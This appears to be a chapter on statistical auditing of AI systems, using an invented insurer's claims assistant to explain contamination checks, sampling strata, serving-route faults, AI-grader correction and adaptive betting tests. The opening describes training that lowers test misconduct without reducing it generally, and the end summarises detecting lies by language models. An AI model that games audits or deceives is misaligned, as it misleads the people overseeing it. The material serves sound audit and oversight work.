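Training a model on items similar to an audit's test items can make its score misleading, even if the developer never trains it on the test items themselves, as Kutasov and colleagues found. Before trying the advice conversations, they generated tens of thousands of dilemmas structured like those in the test, in which the AI had a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on examples in which the AI declined the unethical option.

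With about 30 million tokens of these examples, misconduct on the test fell from 22% to 15%. It fell to about 3% when the examples also explained the ethical reasons, and to about 1% with 85 million tokens. But training on dilemmas like those in the test did not reduce misconduct in separate automated audits. Training on the advice conversations, which looked much less like the test, worked better in those audits. The researchers warn that training on examples so similar to a test makes misconduct harder to detect without reducing it much in general.

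A search for copied text would have missed this overlap, because the dilemmas were new and only their structure was the same. The auditor therefore needs to look for similar tasks as well as similar wording. If an AI model generated the data, the quickest way to do this is to read the instructions the developer gave that model and check whether the developer had a particular test in mind. If the training data closely resembles the test, the score is good evidence only of how the audited model performs on that kind of test. The auditor should then add tests that present the same problem in a different form.

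The more ordinary kind of overlap can arise when the insurer's auditor runs past cases through V5 to see how it would handle a summer storm, because some of those cases may be among the 600,000 that the insurer used for training. Suppose 30 of the auditor's 299 test cases were also used for training. Reading 299 random training cases would give only about a 1.5% chance of finding any of the 30, but searching the training data by case number would find them all.

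If the insurer chose training cases because customers had appealed, removing the 30 will leave test cases that are easier than average. A better arrangement is for the insurer to set aside a random 1% of cases every month and never train on them. That would give the auditor about 12,000 cases from all seasons.

### Legal access to training data

Auditors have no general right to the access that most of these checks need. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to show, before selling them, that they meet its requirements, including those on data. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, explain that either the provider or a notified body carries out this assessment, depending on which official standards exist. The Act gives notified bodies and national authorities ways to see training data when they need it for their work. An auditor hired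 by a company has only the access that the contract provides.

An assistant for household claims is probably not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so the insurer's auditor can't assume that a notified body has seen the data either. Providers of general-purpose models, such as the one the insurer rents, must publish a summary of their training data. The summary can help the auditor list the main sources, but it is too coarse to sample from.

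Cen and Alur argue that every auditor should at least be able to choose a system's inputs and see its outputs. The results are clearly evidence about the system itself, and the company doesn't have to reveal its data. They acknowledge that this access can't show whether the developer followed good practice.

An auditor without access to the data can still ask for the list of batches. Cen and colleagues suggest requiring developers to disclose how they obtained and cleaned their data, and how well it represents different groups. The auditor can interview the staff who prepared a batch to check whether the developer's answers are plausible.

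The auditor can also ask the company to run searches and report the number of matches. To check that the searches work, the auditor can include 20 passages from a website on the company's list of sources and 20 that the auditor has just written. A working search should find most of the first group and none of the second. Searching for audit items reveals them to the company, so the auditor can instead send hashes of the items for the company to compare with hashes of its own documents. This finds only exact copies.

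If the company refuses all of this, the auditor can compare the model's results on older public test items with its results on new items of similar difficulty. Much better results on the older items suggest that the training data included them or something like them. This comparison can cast doubt on a test score, but it can't support a claim that the developer left particular data out.

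## Choosing operational decisions to test

Training data may explain why a system fails, and the auditor can examine the system's operational decisions to find out whom the failures affected. The insurer's assistant made 1.2 million such decisions during the year. Before sampling the records of these decisions, the auditor has to decide what counts as one item.

### Answers, conversations and whole runs

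For a chatbot, one item could be a single answer, a conversation, or everything that one user received. In *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) show how much this choice can change a result. They paid volunteers in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to share their complete ChatGPT histories, and found 15,555 conversations about health. An AI judge scored each answer for safety from 1 to 7, and a conversation counted as high-risk if its worst answer scored 3 or less. About one in five conversations was high-risk, but more than half of the users in every country had at least one.

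The judge then rescored 5,657 of the conversations using a profile of the user drawn from earlier conversations. It changed its rating from low-risk to high-risk for about a quarter of those it had first rated low-risk. In one of them, ChatGPT recommended heavy exercises, which carry little risk for most people, to a user with a history of surgery on the small intestine. The second set of instructions also let the judge take off a point for vulnerable users, which may explain part of the change. But the judge scored the likelihood of harm, its severity and the safeguards on the same scales both times, and all three scores moved towards more risk.

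The insurer's letters could have a similar problem. A letter may be correct on its own and still contradict one the customer received a week earlier. If the claim is that customers get consistent explanations, the sampling unit has to be a customer's whole correspondence.

An agent's run is a sequence of steps, such as reading a file, calling a tool and sending a message. An auditor who samples single steps can miss a failure that arises only from how the steps combine. *Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from business insurance. A manager must review any account with more than $250,000 of losses in the past five years. One agent reads a document showing $210,000 of losses, and the next correctly finds that this is below the limit. A third agent then reads a late document and correctly adds another $75,000. The total is now $285,000, but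 nobody checks it against the limit again, and the system sends a quote without a manager's review. Each step passes its own test, so an auditor who checked every step separately would find nothing wrong.

Even a whole run can be too small a unit. Kurady and colleagues also describe a purchasing agent that may spend up to $100 at a time and $250 a day, and makes three $90 purchases in one day. If each purchase is a separate run, all three runs comply, and the auditor can see the failure only by looking at the whole day. The unit should therefore cover at least as much activity as the rule being tested. These examples are invented and don't show how common such failures are, but *AgentHazard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that operate computers and found that harm often became visible only over several steps.

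The choice of unit also changes the failure rate. If each of n steps fails independently with probability p, the probability that at least one fails is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With 15 steps and a 1% failure rate per step, 14% of runs contain a failure. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) applies the same formula to false alarms in a set of recorded runs with about 15 steps each. An examiner who wrongly flags 1% of sound steps would flag 14% of sound runs, so every flagged step is worth checking a second time. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends reporting the failure rate both per step and per run, because the rate per step helps engineers find the fault, while harm usually comes from a complete run.

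Whole runs take a long time to read, and an auditor may want to check the same run against several rules. In *Write Once, Check Many*, Nagarajan, Panesar and colleagues (2026) had an AI model condense each recorded run into a short factual account, without knowing which rules would be checked. A second copy of the model then checked the account against each rule. This method was clearly more accurate than having the same model read the full record on four of eight sets of rules, and not clearly worse on any. For the longest runs, checking eight rules this way took about a fifth as many tokens.

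These accounts help, but an auditor can't rely on them alone. On rules that combine several facts, the model gave a run that broke the rule a higher suspicion score than one that didn't about 78% of the time when it read the accounts, compared with 71% when it read the full records. The accounts also tended to leave out evidence about what messages said, so the insurer's auditor would still have to read the letters.

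### Dividing the log into strata

For the claim about wrongful denials, each item in the sample is a complete case. The auditor needs a log that records each case's date, outcome, model version and configuration, and which servers or provider ran the model.

Decision logs need to record the model's instructions as well as its version. InfoQ (2026) reports that on 16 April Anthropic added an instruction to its coding agent, Claude Code, that limited the length of replies. Weeks of internal testing had shown no problem, but broader tests later found a 3% drop in quality for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April. If a log recorded only "Opus 4.7", an auditor could not tell which runs included the instruction.

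The auditor then divides the log along whichever lines could separate good results from bad ones:

| Divide by | Strata for the insurer | A failure that the average could hide |
|---|---|---|
| Version and configuration | V1 to V5, split where instructions changed | One version denies valid cases |
| Capability | Facts, recommendations, letters | Correct recommendations come with misleading letters |
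| Outcome | Approvals, ordinary denials, denials of large losses | A few wrong denials cost customers their homes |
| Affected group | Customers who write in a second language, and everyone else | The assistant misunderstands one group |
| Serving route | Main provider, backup provider | The backup runs a faulty copy |

One case can provide evidence about all three capabilities, so dividing by capability requires no extra cases. Combining the other four divisions would give 5 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 60 strata, many of them nearly empty. The auditor can instead put all second-language customers in one stratum and divide everyone else by version and outcome, which gives 16 strata. Each case must belong to exactly one stratum, or the auditor can't work out its chance of selection. If the insurer used the backup provider for only a few days, those days could be a stratum too.

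Severe outcomes should make up a larger share of the sample than of the log. Suppose 1,200 of the year's 120,000 denials involve losses above $50,000. A random sample of 299 denials would include about three of them, too few to learn much about the decisions that hurt customers most. The auditor can draw 59 denials from those 1,200 and correct for their overrepresentation when calculating the overall rate.

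Complaints belong in a separate, targeted sample. If 12 of 40 complaints are justified, 30% is a poor estimate of the error rate for other decisions, because customers who complain differ from those who don't. Complaints are more useful for finding kinds of error. If several concern misread dates on handwritten forms, the auditor can make handwritten forms a stratum and draw new cases from it. Cases that led to complaints also stay on the list for the random sample, since removing them would make the AI system look better than it was.

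BareMetalCyber's exam-preparation course for AI auditors gives a practical reason to draw a random sample as well. If all the cases are targeted, the company can accuse the auditor of picking bad ones.

### A fault in one version

Dividing by version helps most when a faulty version made few of the decisions. Suppose V3 made 5% of the insurer's decisions and wrongly recommended denial in 10% of its cases, while the other four versions made no errors. (These invented rates are simpler than the earlier ones.) The error rate across all the year's decisions is then 5% × 10%, or 0.5%.

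A random sample of 60 cases from the whole year would contain about three from V3. The chance that it includes at least one wrongful denial is:

1 − 0.995⁶⁰ ≈ 26%

With a sample of 25 items, the size EY used in European platform audits, the chance would be 12%. If the auditor instead draws 29 cases from V3, the chance rises to 1 − 0.9²⁹, or about 95%. A random sample from the whole year would need 598 cases to reach 95%.

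The auditor doesn't know in advance that V3 is the faulty version, so the fair comparison is with 29 cases from each of the five versions, or 145 in all, which is still about a quarter of 598. This reduction depends on dividing the log into groups that separate the faulty cases from the rest. If the fault lay in a backup provider that all five versions used, dividing by version would make little difference.

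Suppose the 145 cases contain three wrongful denials, all from V3. Three in 145 is 2.1%, but this isn't the rate for the year, because V3 supplied a fifth of the sample and only a twentieth of the decisions. To correct for this, the auditor multiplies each version's failure rate by its share of the population and adds the results:

weighted rate = W₁ × x₁/n₁ + W₂ × x₂/n₂ + … + W₅ × x₅/n₅

For each version, W is its share of all decisions, n the number of cases tested and x the number of failures. Only V3 had failures, so the weighted rate is 0.05 × 3/29, or about 0.5%. Counting decisions gives the same rate. Each of V3's 29 cases represents 60,000/29, or about 2,069 decisions, so its three failures represent about 6,200 wrongful denials among 1.2 million decisions.

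The sample therefore gives three different rates:

| Rate | Calculation | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| 10.3% | 3/29 | How often did V3 wrongly recommend denial? |
| 2.1% | 3/145 | What share of the tested cases failed? |
| 0.5% | 0.05 × 3/29 | How often did the assistant wrongly recommend denial over the year? |

The insurer needs the first rate to decide whether to reopen V3's cases. The third can be used to check the claim that wrongful denials made up no more than 1% of the year's cases. The second would be the year's rate only if each version had made a fifth of the decisions, and an auditor who reported it as the year's rate would wrongly suggest that the claim was false.

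The weighted rate doesn't prove the claim either. For a version with 29 clean cases, the upper bound on its rate at 95% confidence is 9.8%. V1 made a third of the decisions, so it could add more than three percentage points to the year's rate. Taking equal samples from each version is good for finding a faulty one, but estimating the overall rate precisely requires more cases from the versions that made the most decisions.

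### Faults on some serving routes

Two customers can use the same model version on the same day and get different results because different servers handle their requests. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes how this happened with Claude in August and September 2025. From 5 August, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer inputs, and the answers got worse. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed requests made the problem much more common.

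The share of misrouted requests depended on when and where customers used the model:

| Sonnet 4 requests | Share misrouted | Chance that 299 random requests include one |
|---|---|---|
| When the fault began | 0.8% | 91% |
| Worst hour, 31 August | 16% | Almost 100% |
| Through Amazon Bedrock, at its peak | 0.18% | 42% |
| Through Google Cloud's Vertex AI | Less than 0.0004% | About 0.1% |

An auditor who tested Sonnet 4 through Vertex AI would almost certainly have missed the fault. The result would have been accurate for Vertex AI customers but misleading for those who bought the model directly from Anthropic. Another fault in the same weeks sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. It occurred only on some of Anthropic's own servers, so it did not affect customers who used the model through Amazon or Google.

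The routing was also "sticky", so once a request had gone to a wrong server, the follow-up requests probably went there too. An auditor would therefore learn little more from ten messages in one conversation than from one. Stickiness also concentrated the harm on some users, but about 30% of Claude Code users in this period still had at least one message misrouted, a much higher proportion than the share of requests misrouted even in the worst hour.

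Anthropic's tests did not show the decline that users reported, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy controls also limited engineers' access to the conversations where things had gone wrong. The company has since said that it will continuously run quality tests on the systems customers use. An outside auditor can approximate this by sampling decisions from every route, if the log records the route.

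### Separating version from time

Differences between versions in the divided log may not be effects of the model. Of the 15,555 ChatGPT health conversations, 14,420 (92.7%) each used exactly one major model. The other 1,135 don't fit into any one version's stratum. An auditor should give them their own stratum, because some probably continued across a change of model and may be longer than average.

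Among the single-model conversations, the high-risk share rose with each main model from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1 in all four countries, although GPT-4o and GPT-5 were almost level. It then fell with GPT-5.2, for which there were far fewer conversations:

| Country | GPT-3.5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 10.9% | 28.9% | 13.8% |
| Brazil | 6.2% | 34.6% | 29.7% |
| Nigeria | 4.6% | 30.4% | 10.0% |
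| Pakistan | 22.2% | 37.1% | 23.7% |

Differences in who used each model can't explain the whole rise in the high-risk share. Among the 240 users who had taken health questions to both GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found that the share was 19.0% with GPT-5 and 27.8% with GPT-5.1. The order of the models also stayed the same after the researchers adjusted for country and type of question.

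But the same person's GPT-5.1 conversations mostly came later, when users may have been sicker or may have trusted ChatGPT with more serious problems. Question type is too broad a category to rule this out, since questions about a mild cough and about chest pain both concern symptoms. The researchers accept that they can't fully separate the effect of the model from the effect of when it was used. They reasonably conclude only that risk did not decline as ChatGPT was upgraded.

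Using the conversation as the unit may also have contributed. Because each conversation took the score of its worst answer, longer conversations had more chances of a low score. If each answer independently has a 5% chance of being high-risk, about 14% of three-answer conversations and 26% of six-answer conversations will be high-risk. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella suggest that newer models may keep people talking for longer. If so, a newer model could look worse per conversation without being worse per answer, so an auditor should compare models on both measures.

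The percentages describe paid volunteers who were willing to share their histories, not all users in the four countries. They are based on an AI judge's ratings of risk, and the researchers had no information about the volunteers' health outcomes.

The insurer used V1 to V5 in turn, so its log has the same weakness. It could avoid this with each future version by randomly sending half of new cases to the new version and half to the old one for the first two weeks. The two halves would differ in customers and weather only by chance, so a clear difference in failure rates would come from the version.

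### Outcomes that nobody sees

The insurer's auditor can judge a denial from the documents and the policy, whether or not the customer appealed. Many other decisions can't be judged this way. When a hiring tool rejects an applicant, nobody sees how that person would have done the job, and a lender never learns whether someone it turned down would have repaid the loan. The records contain outcomes only for the people the system accepted, so an auditor can use them to find bad acceptances but not mistaken rejections.

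A larger sample of rejections doesn't help, because the outcome is missing from all of them. The auditor can ask experienced recruiters to reassess some of the applications without seeing the tool's decision. This is worth doing, but it shows only whether people agree with the tool, and they may make the same mistakes. To get more direct evidence, an employer has to give some rejected applicants a chance, for example by interviewing a random 2% of them and hiring those who do well. A random trial like this may be too dangerous where a wrong acceptance could injure someone.

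A similar gap appears when a company reviews only the decisions that look doubtful. To fill it, *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) proposes that staff review every decision with a confidence score below a threshold and spot-check the rest at random with a known probability. Each error they find is then weighted in inverse proportion to its chance of review.

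Suppose the insurer's staff review all 1,000 low-confidence recommendations in a month and a random 2% of the other 9,000, or 180. They find 80 errors in the first group and three in the second. Each of those three represents 50 errors, because staff reviewed one in 50 of that group, so the estimated total is 80 + 3 × 50 = 230 errors, or 2.3% of all recommendations. The 83 errors that staff found are 0.8% of the 10,000 recommendations and 7.0% of the 1,180 they reviewed, but neither figure is the assistant's error rate. The estimate of 230 is rough because 150 of those errors are extrapolated from only three.

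Gibbs and colleagues also use the results to adjust the threshold. They raise it when a spot check finds an error, so that staff review more decisions, and lower it slightly when staff find an error among the low-confidence decisions. Over time, this keeps the share of errors that escape review close to a chosen target. In the example, about 147 of the 230 errors (64%) escaped, so most companies would want a much higher threshold. The guarantee assumes that reviewers recognise every error, and it is weak when errors are rare. The weighting also requires every decision to have some chance of review, because the reviewed decisions can't represent high-confidence ones if staff never check any of those.

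### Hiring-tool audits in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires employers that use automated tools to screen applicants to have an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary, but it leaves the choice of data largely open. The auditor calculates the share of each sex and racial group that the tool selects, then divides each share by the highest one. If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's "impact ratio" is 0.8. By a common rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible discrimination.

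New York City's guidance, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, 2023), tells auditors to use historical data, meaning records of the tool's real decisions. If there is too little, they may use test data, for which the department set no standards. An audit can cover a limited period or region if its summary explains why. It can also pool records from several employers. An employer may rely on a pooled audit if it contributed data or is using the tool for the first time.

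In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected 44 published reports containing 116 audits. Three quarters of the reports used historical data, 16% used test data, and it was unclear which the rest used. In some audits, the test data consisted of random numbers in place of applicants' scores, which may satisfy the law but can't show how the tool treats people.

Many of the audits based on real decisions were weaker because they pooled data from several employers. Employers set different cut-off scores for the same tool, so each is in effect using a different configuration. A tool could therefore treat applicants fairly on average across ten employers but unfairly at one of them. Gerchick and colleagues often couldn't tell how much of the data came from the employer that published the audit. They also had trouble comparing 2023 audits with those from 2024, because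 the reports lacked version numbers or other signs of whether the tool had changed.

The guidance lets auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. This avoids unstable ratios, but it removes the groups about which least is known. In practice, it often excluded Native American and Pacific Islander applicants. An auditor concerned about a small group would instead collect more of its records, for example from a longer period.

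Many applicants also don't state their race or sex, and the guidance forbids auditors to infer them. In 83% of the audits, this information was missing for some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much difference this could make. If a group has a known applicants, of whom the tool selected s, and x applicants have no recorded group, the group's true selection rate lies between:

s / (a + x) and (s + x) / (a + x)

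Both limits assume that all x applicants belong to the group. The lower limit also assumes that the tool rejected them all, and the upper limit that it selected them all. In the example above, suppose another 50 applicants didn't state their sex. The women's selection rate could then be anywhere from 40/150 to 90/150, or 27% to 60%. If the men's rate stays at 50%, the impact ratio could be anywhere from 0.53 to 1.2.

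Among the audits that reported how many applicants lacked this information, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8 under these extreme assumptions. The share was 28% when the researchers assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the others. The second assumption is more plausible, but nobody can check it without the missing information, so many published ratios are weaker evidence of fairness than they appear.

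The city's enforcement had similar weaknesses. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes a review that the New York State Comptroller published in December 2025. The department had examined 32 published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same 32. The difference came from how the two teams examined the audits, so a larger sample would not have removed it.

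The department also relied on complaints to find employers who broke the law. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, 75% were misrouted and never reached the department. A low number of complaints was therefore no evidence that employers were complying.

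## How many items to test, when to stop and what to report

The insurer's auditor now has a population, a checked list and a way of choosing versions and cases. Suppose the auditor has time for 300 checks, where one check means judging one output, such as a recommendation or a letter. A single case supplies outputs for all three capabilities, but someone has to judge each one, so the number of checks is a better measure of the work than the number of cases.

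If all 300 checks come from one population and none finds a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1% at 95% confidence. If the auditor wants a separate conclusion for each of the 15 cells in the insurer's grid, an even split leaves 20 checks per cell and a bound of 13.9%. The auditor can also concentrate on three high-risk cells:

| Plan | Clean checks | Upper bound | Chance of finding a failure if the true rate is 10% |
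|---|---|---|---|
| One population | 300 | 1.0% | Almost 100% |
| Even split | 20 in each of 15 cells | 13.9% in each | 88% in each |
| Uneven split, high-risk cells | 59 in each of 3 cells | 5.0% in each | 99.8% in each |
| Uneven split, other cells | 10 in each of 12 cells | 25.9% in each | 65% in each |

The three high-risk cells might be the recommendations of V1 (which made the most decisions), V4 (which misread handwritten forms) and V5 (which is still in use). Ten checks are too few to show that a cell works well, but they would almost certainly reveal a cell that fails half the time. The auditor should publish the 25.9% as well as the 5%, because readers may otherwise assume that the 5% applies everywhere.

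Drawing 15 conclusions also gives the auditor 15 chances to be wrong. If every cell really failed 13.9% of the time, at least one cell would pass all 20 checks in 54% of audits. To be 95% confident in all 15 bounds together, the auditor can use 99.67% confidence for each, which raises the bound for 20 clean checks from 13.9% to 24.8%.

A plan that allows no failures can also fail good systems. Suppose the assistant's true rate of wrongful denial is 0.2%, within the 1% limit. A random sample of 299 cases would contain at least one wrongful denial 45% of the time. With 600 cases, the auditor can accept one failure and still support the claim that the rate is within the limit, and the same assistant passes 66% of the time instead of 55%. The auditor has to set the number of failures allowed before testing starts.

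### When to pool results

Pooling is sound when the claim covers the whole mix and the sample reflects that mix. If the auditor checks 100 recommendations, divided among the five versions in proportion to their decisions, and finds no wrongful denials, the bound for the year is 3.0%. If the auditor instead checks 20 recommendations from each version and again finds no wrongful denials, the bound is 4.6%, because V1 made a third of the decisions and could have failed up to 13.9% of the time.

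A result pooled across model versions supports a claim about a single version only if the auditor has evidence that the versions behave alike. It never supports a claim about a capability other than the one tested.

### More cases or repeated runs

An auditor who tests a version can run each case several times. This averages out the chance variation in the system's answers, but not the luck in which cases the auditor drew. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured both with 16 models and 99 recent programming problems, using two prompts and five runs for each. With N problems and R runs of each, the variance of the average score is:

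(B + W/R) / N

B is the variance in success rates between problems, and W is the average variance between runs of the same problem. Repeating each problem endlessly would eliminate the uncertainty due to W but not the uncertainty due to B. On this benchmark, that would have narrowed the confidence interval by 14% for the median model and by 23% at most. Doubling the number of problems narrows it by 29%. Repetition helped so little because the models got the same result on all five runs for about 80% of the problems.

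New cases can cost much more than repeated runs, because someone has to work out the right answer to each. If a new case costs C and each run costs c, the number of runs that gives the smallest variance for a fixed budget is:

R* = √(W × C / (B × c))

The ratio W/B was about 0.28 on this benchmark. If the insurer's auditor needs 40 minutes to establish the right decision in a case, and each run and comparison takes one minute, about three runs per case are best. If each run and comparison takes ten minutes, one run is best. The researchers used a setting that keeps the models' answers fairly consistent, and other settings could raise the ratio, so the auditor should estimate W/B from a small pilot with two or three runs per case.

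*Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (2026) divides a fixed budget between testing different tasks and repeating selected ones. On LiveCodeBench, another programming test, its intervals were on average narrower than those from uniform random sampling for 15 of 16 model configurations. With the same 1,100 outputs, the median reduction in width was 30.6%.

Repeated runs of one case don't count as separate cases, however the auditor divides the budget. When Zhou, Wen and colleagues treated all 495 runs of a model under one prompt as independent, the interval for performance on new problems was about half as wide as it should have been. Repetition matters more when the claim is about consistency, or about what an attacker could achieve by trying again.

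### Combining AI grading with human checks

An AI grader can judge thousands of outputs for the price of a few human checks, but its mistakes then become part of the result. Auditors can correct for this with a method called prediction-powered inference. In its simplest form:

estimated failure rate = AI's rate on all outputs + (human rate − AI's rate on the human-checked sample)

Suppose an AI grader fails 4% of 3,000 letters written by V5. People check 300 of those letters, chosen at random, and fail 6% of them, whereas the AI failed 3% of the same 300. The AI's rate was three percentage points too low on that sample, so the estimate for all 3,000 letters rises from 4% to 7%. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) explains that the human sample removes the grader's systematic error, and each additional AI-graded item makes the estimate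 more precise without adding bias.

How much the AI grades help depends on ρ, the correlation between AI and human scores. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives a formula for the number of human checks that would be equally informative on their own:

effective human checks = n / (1 − ρ² × (1 − n/N))

Here n is the number of human-checked outputs and N is the number of AI-graded ones. If n is 300 and N is 3,000, the human sample is equivalent to about 469 checks when ρ² is 0.4, but only 366 when ρ² is 0.2. Arawjo recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4 and at least 30 human checks for each system under comparison. The auditor must choose the human-checked outputs at random and must not have used them to adjust the grader.

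High agreement between the grader and people isn't a safe reason to skip the correction, though auditors often do so. Arawjo simulated comparisons between systems of equal quality, in which a sound test should report a difference only 5% of the time. One biased grader scored 0.81 for agreement with people on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect. Its few disagreements consistently favoured the same side, so tests that used it reported a false difference about 37% of the time.

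The arithmetic of bias is simple for pass-or-fail grades. Let θ be the share of outputs that are correct, q₁ the share of correct outputs that the grader passes, and q₀ the share of failures that it catches. The grader then passes this share of all outputs:

θ × q₁ + (1 − θ) × (1 − q₀)

Suppose a grader passes 95% of correct letters and flags 60% of bad ones. If 2% of a version's letters are bad, the grader flags 6.1% of them all. If 20% are bad, it flags 16%. The grader therefore overstates the error rate of the better version and understates that of the worse one.

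A grader that is more accurate on one version than on the other can rank them in the wrong order. Fiedler (2026), *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, used an AI grader to compare two models on biology questions with known answers. The first model was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but the raw grades put it 12.7 points behind, with a confidence interval that excluded a tie. Correcting both models' grades with one shared set of error rates put it 33 points behind. Prediction-powered inference, with a separate human-checked sample for each model, correctly put the first model ahead but overestimated its lead at 14.9 points, with an interval that excluded the true value. The grader was barely better than chance at telling the first model's right answers from its wrong ones. In such cases, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim instead of looking for a better correction.

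The insurer's auditor therefore needs human checks for every version, even when the same AI grades all of them. Rare failures need a different design, because if 1% of letters are bad, 30 human checks will miss all the bad ones 74% of the time, and a poor grader may look perfect. The auditor can instead have people read every letter the AI grader marks as bad and a random 299 of those it passes. If all 299 are sound, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of the passed letters are bad, however inaccurate the grader is.

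### Why stopping at a good result is a problem

An ordinary confidence level applies only if the auditor fixed the sample size beforehand. Each of the five tests in GAO's table, from no failures in 45 items to four in 158, passes a population with a 5% failure rate at most 10% of the time. Suppose an auditor starts with 45 items, enlarges the sample to the next size in the table whenever there are too many failures, and stops at the first pass. A population with a 5% failure rate would then pass about 22% of the time, because it has up to five chances.

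The same thing happens to auditors looking for failures. An auditor who recalculates a p-value after every item, and stops when it falls below 0.05, will eventually report a problem in a system that has none. Yet auditors have good reasons to look at results as they come in, since they can use early failures to decide where to search next and each check costs money.

### Testing by betting

*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that remains valid when the auditor chooses each item based on earlier results and stops at any time. In this test, the auditor starts with an imaginary dollar and bets against the system.

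For example, suppose no group of cases should fail more than 5% of the time, and the auditor suspects that one group fails 20% of the time. The auditor draws a case at random from that group. If it fails, the auditor multiplies the money by 0.20/0.05, or 4. If it passes, the auditor multiplies by 0.80/0.95, or 0.84. At a true failure rate of 5%, the average multiplier is:

0.05 × 4 + 0.95 × 0.842 = 1

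The game is then fair, and at lower failure rates the auditor tends to lose money. The chance of ever turning $1 into $20 in such a game is at most 1 in 20, whichever groups the auditor bets on and whenever they stop. An auditor who reaches $20 can therefore report a failing group with at most a 5% risk of a false alarm. Three failures in the first nine cases would be enough, since they would turn $1 into about $22.80 (4³ × 0.842⁶).

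The zero-failure formula is an extreme bet in the other direction. An auditor who bets everything on zero failures multiplies the money by 1/0.95 after each pass and reaches $20 after 59 passes, but loses it all at the first failure. A more cautious bet, on a failure rate of 1%, takes 73 passes without a failure to reach $20, but an occasional failure doesn't wipe out the money.

Zhou, Vossler and colleagues test two hypotheses. The first is that every group above a minimum size, such as 5% of inputs, meets the required standard. The second is that the auditor's search will find a failing group within a set number of tests. The system fails the audit if they reject the first hypothesis and passes if they reject the second. The two can't both be true, so the overall risk of a false conclusion stays at 5% without further adjustment.

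The researchers also prove that no valid test can usefully pass a system before the auditor has spent the budget, because the search might still find a failing group. A test can fail a system at any time. A pass shows that the whole system is sound only if the search is certain to eventually find a failing group if one exists, and even then only in the limit of a very large budget.

In their first experiment, the researchers took 448 science questions and simulated a system that was weak in chemistry. In the worst version, its accuracy in chemistry was 25% to 40%, well below the required 85%. They ran each audit 100 times with up to 250 questions. The most successful betting method estimated the failure rate during the audit and allowed for a slow start. An auditor who already knew the weak subject could finish in 15 to 25 questions. Audits that followed a plan fixed in advance often missed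 the weakness and passed the system. That result was correct for the search they had made, but readers could easily mistake it for proof that the system was sound.

The second experiment used a real system that extracts 28 kinds of social information, such as housing problems, from hospital notes. The system agreed with human experts on 88% of 2,268 items, above the required 83%, but 11 of the 28 categories fell below 83%, and the worst was at 58%. The search program started without any accuracy figures but learned to concentrate on the weak categories.

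The guarantee holds only if the verdicts are correct and the auditor draws cases at random from within each chosen group. If the auditor writes new cases instead, the result applies only to cases written in that way. A betting audit also doesn't estimate how often the system fails, so the insurer's auditor could use one to search for groups the system handles badly, such as customers who send handwritten forms, and estimate the failure rate from a separate random sample.

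### Review during continuous use

Gibbs and colleagues address a continuous version of the same problem, in which staff review low-confidence decisions and spot-check the rest. They prove that the expected share of errors escaping review differs from its target by no more than:

(1/η + 1/γ) / n

Here γ is the probability of a spot check, η controls how far the confidence threshold moves after an error, and n is the expected number of errors so far. The proof assumes nothing about how errors arise or how good the confidence scores are. Poor scores lead to more reviews, not to a higher share of missed errors. The proof does assume that reviewers are always right, and the efficiency analysis treats every review as equally costly.

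The guarantee takes time to become useful. With 2% spot checks, η = 0.05 and the 230 errors in the insurer's example month, the margin is 70/230, or 30 percentage points. After a year at the same rate, it is 2.5 points. The insurer could also use a variant that limits escaped errors as a share of all decisions. With 10,000 decisions a month, the variant's margin is 0.7 points after the first month.

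The three methods mostly worked as intended in tests. On 7,040 chatbot responses that people had rated for safety, with confidence scores from GPT-5.4, the share of unsafe responses that went unreviewed stayed close to the target. On a second set, which included attacks designed to fool automated judges, two of the methods slightly exceeded the target. All three required considerably less review than random selection, which would have to cover 90% of decisions to catch 90% of errors.

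### When more items don't help

A larger sample helps only if its items contain the information the auditor needs. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks to act as auditors. They varied the networks' size, number of queries and access to the audited model's internal calculations.

The first task was to estimate the difference in average predictions between two groups of people. Increasing the number of queries from 4 to 100 reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 for all but the smallest networks, while more access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The second task was to detect whether a developer had answered a query with the model's response to a different input. Networks that saw only the final predictions did no better than chance, however many queries they had.

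The third task was to tell lies from honest replies by four language models. The score is the probability of ranking a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest reply:

| Information available | Score |
|---|---|
| 3,000 replies, no internal access | 0.90 |
| 100 replies, one internal layer | 0.92 |
| 3,000 replies, one internal layer | 0.98 |

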